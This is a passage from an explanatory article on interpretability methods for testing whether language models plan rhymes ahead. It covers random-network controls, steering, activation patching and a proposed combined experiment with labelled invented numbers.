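A small p means that random networks rarely match the result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, an early Google language model, with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them from the probes on random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The researchers explain that the word vectors already contain much of this information, and that it survives a pass through random layers.

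For rhyme, the best comparison is probably a network with trained word vectors and random layers. Méloux and colleagues used one to study how a small language model represents the location of places. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The vector for "fright" may similarly contain information about the word's sound, and random attention could carry some of it to the line break. If a probe does better on the fully trained network than on this one, then training increased the information at the line break, but that result doesn't show whether the network is planning a rhyme or only copying the sound.

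Jacopin applied the same idea to steering. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a rhyme feature at the best position made the target word nearly ten million times as likely. In versions with random or shuffled weights, the largest increase was 99-fold, so the effect depends on what the network has learned.

Most random features in the trained networks also had their largest effect at the last token, so an experiment that looks for a planning site needs random features at every position as controls, as well as random networks.

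### Interventions that create unnatural states

Steering and ablation can put a network into a state that no text would produce, and its behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works. In all seven of Jacopin's combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the features he tried to suppress were already inactive at the last token, so suppressing them only pushed the hidden state in the opposite direction from each feature. The features never do this on their own because their activity cannot be negative.

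The strength of an intervention is also hard to compare across models. Jacopin rebuilt the steering vectors used by Maar and colleagues and found lengths of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both by 1.5 disturbs the two models by very different amounts.

A disruptive intervention can pass a test for planning. In one of Nainani and colleagues' Python problems, suppressing features for the word "for" made the model write code with invalid syntax. The next token and later tokens changed, and "for" disappeared, so the result met both of their criteria. They excluded this case because "for" was already in the prompt.

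Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it uses hidden states from a real run, but the combination of state and text may still be unnatural. If the text contains "fright" and the patched line-break state comes from a poem with "fear", the network receives two different rhyme sounds. Researchers can check that the patching works as intended. When Jacopin patched poems with their own hidden states, the outputs stayed the same in all 42 runs. When he used a state from a poem with the same rhyme sound, correct rhymes fell from 136 to 114 out of 420, a difference that could be due to chance.

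A patch can also miss a pathway that the network uses. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting A to 0 when the input is 1 doesn't change the output, because B is still 1, but setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does. Gemma 3 27B seems to resemble this system, since it can get the rhyme from either the rhyme word or the line break.

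### Extra computation without lookahead

A network can also do better on a task that calls for lookahead without using any information about the future. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner tested whether this had happened in their lookahead network, which bases each prediction partly on five sampled five-token continuations.

One task used a version of the 3-SAT logic puzzles in which each broken condition made a sequence about 4.5 times less likely instead of impossible. The four-layer lookahead network predicted 88.9% of digits correctly, compared with 87.8% for an ordinary four-layer network and 88.6% for an ordinary five-layer one.

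The researchers then made the continuations almost random without retraining the network. Its performance fell only slightly on the logic puzzles and on a task of filling in missing letters. The researchers suggest that the network may have used the extra positions for additional computation on these tasks. Performance fell rapidly on a third task, producing word forms such as "sparking" from "spark", so the content of the continuations mattered there.

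Avoiding dead ends therefore doesn't establish that a network looks ahead, even if it was designed to. The experimenter also has to change what the network represents about the future while keeping the amount of computation the same.

### A combined test on a couplet

A stronger test would keep the rhyme word fixed and change only the planned ending. This requires different first lines that end on the same word, because second lines sampled from a single first line all share the same hidden state at the line break. For example, a model might follow "The room was dark, I shook with fright" with a line ending on "night", and "A lamp came on and eased my fright" with a line ending on "light".

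The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect many such pairs. Use half of them to choose the layers to patch and the other half to measure the effect.
2. Let the model process the first line normally. Then stop every position in the second line from attending to the first line, apart from the line break, and check that the model still writes fluent lines that rhyme.
3. In the "night" poem, replace the hidden states at the line break with those from the "light" poem, and sample second lines.
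4. Remove the last word of each new line. Have the unaltered model complete the line without the first line, and record how often it chooses "light".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a change of subject only. To do this, take the difference between the line-break states of two lines that end in "fear", one about a lamp and one about a dark room, and add it to the original state of the "night" poem.

The attention block in step 2 has to start after the line break so that the line break can still collect information from the first line. Information from the first line can then reach the second only through the line break. If the model can no longer rhyme, either the line break doesn't hold enough information or the block has disrupted the model. A narrower block would be less disruptive. Hanna and Ameisen altered only two attention probabilities in five heads when they tested how Qwen3 models retrieve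 a rhyme.

Step 4 tests whether the earlier words suit the new ending. "Night" and "light" share a sound, so a general preference for words associated with that sound would not favour either. Step 5 tests whether the subject explains the result. "Light" does not rhyme with "fear", so the two extra lines should differ in subject without containing a plan to end on "light".

The percentages in this example are invented. Before any change, 20% of the lines end on "light", and the wording leads to "light" in 20% of completions.

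| What the result would support | Ends on "light" after full swap | Ends on "light" after change of subject | Wording leads to "light" after full swap | Wording leads to "light" after change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 70 | 25 | 55 | 24 |
| A stored ending that the model uses only for the last word | 70 | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| Constraint satisfaction, with the subject as a constraint | 70 | 68 | 55 | 54 |
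| No stored ending at the line break | 21 | 20 | 20 | 21 |

Only the first row would count as lookahead for the words in the middle of the line. In the second row, the model has a plan but does not prepare for it. Without step 5, the third row would look the same as lookahead. The fourth row would favour constraint satisfaction, but the model could still hold a plan spread over several positions.

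### Changing the next step

The combined test doesn't show whether the model represents what would follow from its next word. To find out, the experimenter could first use the full swap to give the model "light" as its ending, then force the second line to begin "The stars", which suits "night" better. The line-break state is already fixed by then, so any revised plan has to appear at "stars" or later.

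Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe gives "light" a probability of 70% at the line break and 30% after the model writes "stars". The represented ending has changed, but constraint satisfaction could explain the change, since "stars" is now in the context and often appears near "night".

The experimenter would therefore restore "light" in the hidden state at "stars" and let the model continue. If wording such as "The stars gave way to morning light" rose from 5% to 40% of lines, that would be evidence of lookahead, because the represented ending would be changing the words that lead to it. If the middle of the line stayed the same, the drop at "stars" would probably be only an association.

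A model could also keep "light" as its goal throughout and, after "stars", choose words that still lead to "light". The probe would then show no drop, so a stable representation is not evidence against lookahead. In that case, the experimenter would replace the representation of "light" with that of "night" at "stars" and check whether the model stops choosing words that lead to "light".

### Networks with known answers

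A negative result from the combined test would mean little without a positive control, a network known to plan. Among the networks studied so far, the ones that play Sokoban come closest, but they can't serve as the control because the test requires writing couplets.

To train a model that plans, an experimenter could add a vector at the line break that represents the last word of the second line, and use only second lines whose wording suits that word. The text does not reveal the word in advance, so the vector would help the model predict every word in the line, and training would teach the model to use it. The combined test should then produce the result in the first row of the table. This method is safer than training on couplets that were written by choosing the ending first, because a model trained on those could learn to write suitable middle words and then pick an ending to match.

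A single-layer network would be a suitable negative control. Its attention reads only the word vectors, so no later position can retrieve anything the network computed at the line break. A probe at the line break might still predict the ending, because attention can bring in the rhyme word. If step 3 changed the endings in this network, the procedure would have to contain an error.

### The effect of studying only successes

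Researchers often analyse only the cases where a model succeeded, which can make planning look more common than it is. Suppose a model plans 20% of its couplets, and rhymes correctly in 90% of the planned couplets but only 50% of the unplanned ones. Planned successes are then 18% of all couplets, and unplanned successes are 40%. Planned couplets therefore make up 31% of the successes (18/58).

The choice of test problems can also affect comparisons between models. Nainani and colleagues kept only programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved, so the text-only version could not exceed its score. This further weakens their evidence that instruction tuning refines planning.

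Maar and colleagues chose easy questions for their experiment on "a" and "an", keeping only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly. They described the chosen questions as "highly suggestive". Their finding that all 23 models adjust the article may not hold when the noun is harder to guess. Jenner and colleagues were even stricter in selecting the chess puzzles they used to study Leela.

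Some selection is unavoidable, because a model that never rhymes can't be tested for planned rhymes. But experimenters can report how many cases they excluded and run the same test on the failures. A model can look ahead even when it fails, as many of Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest.
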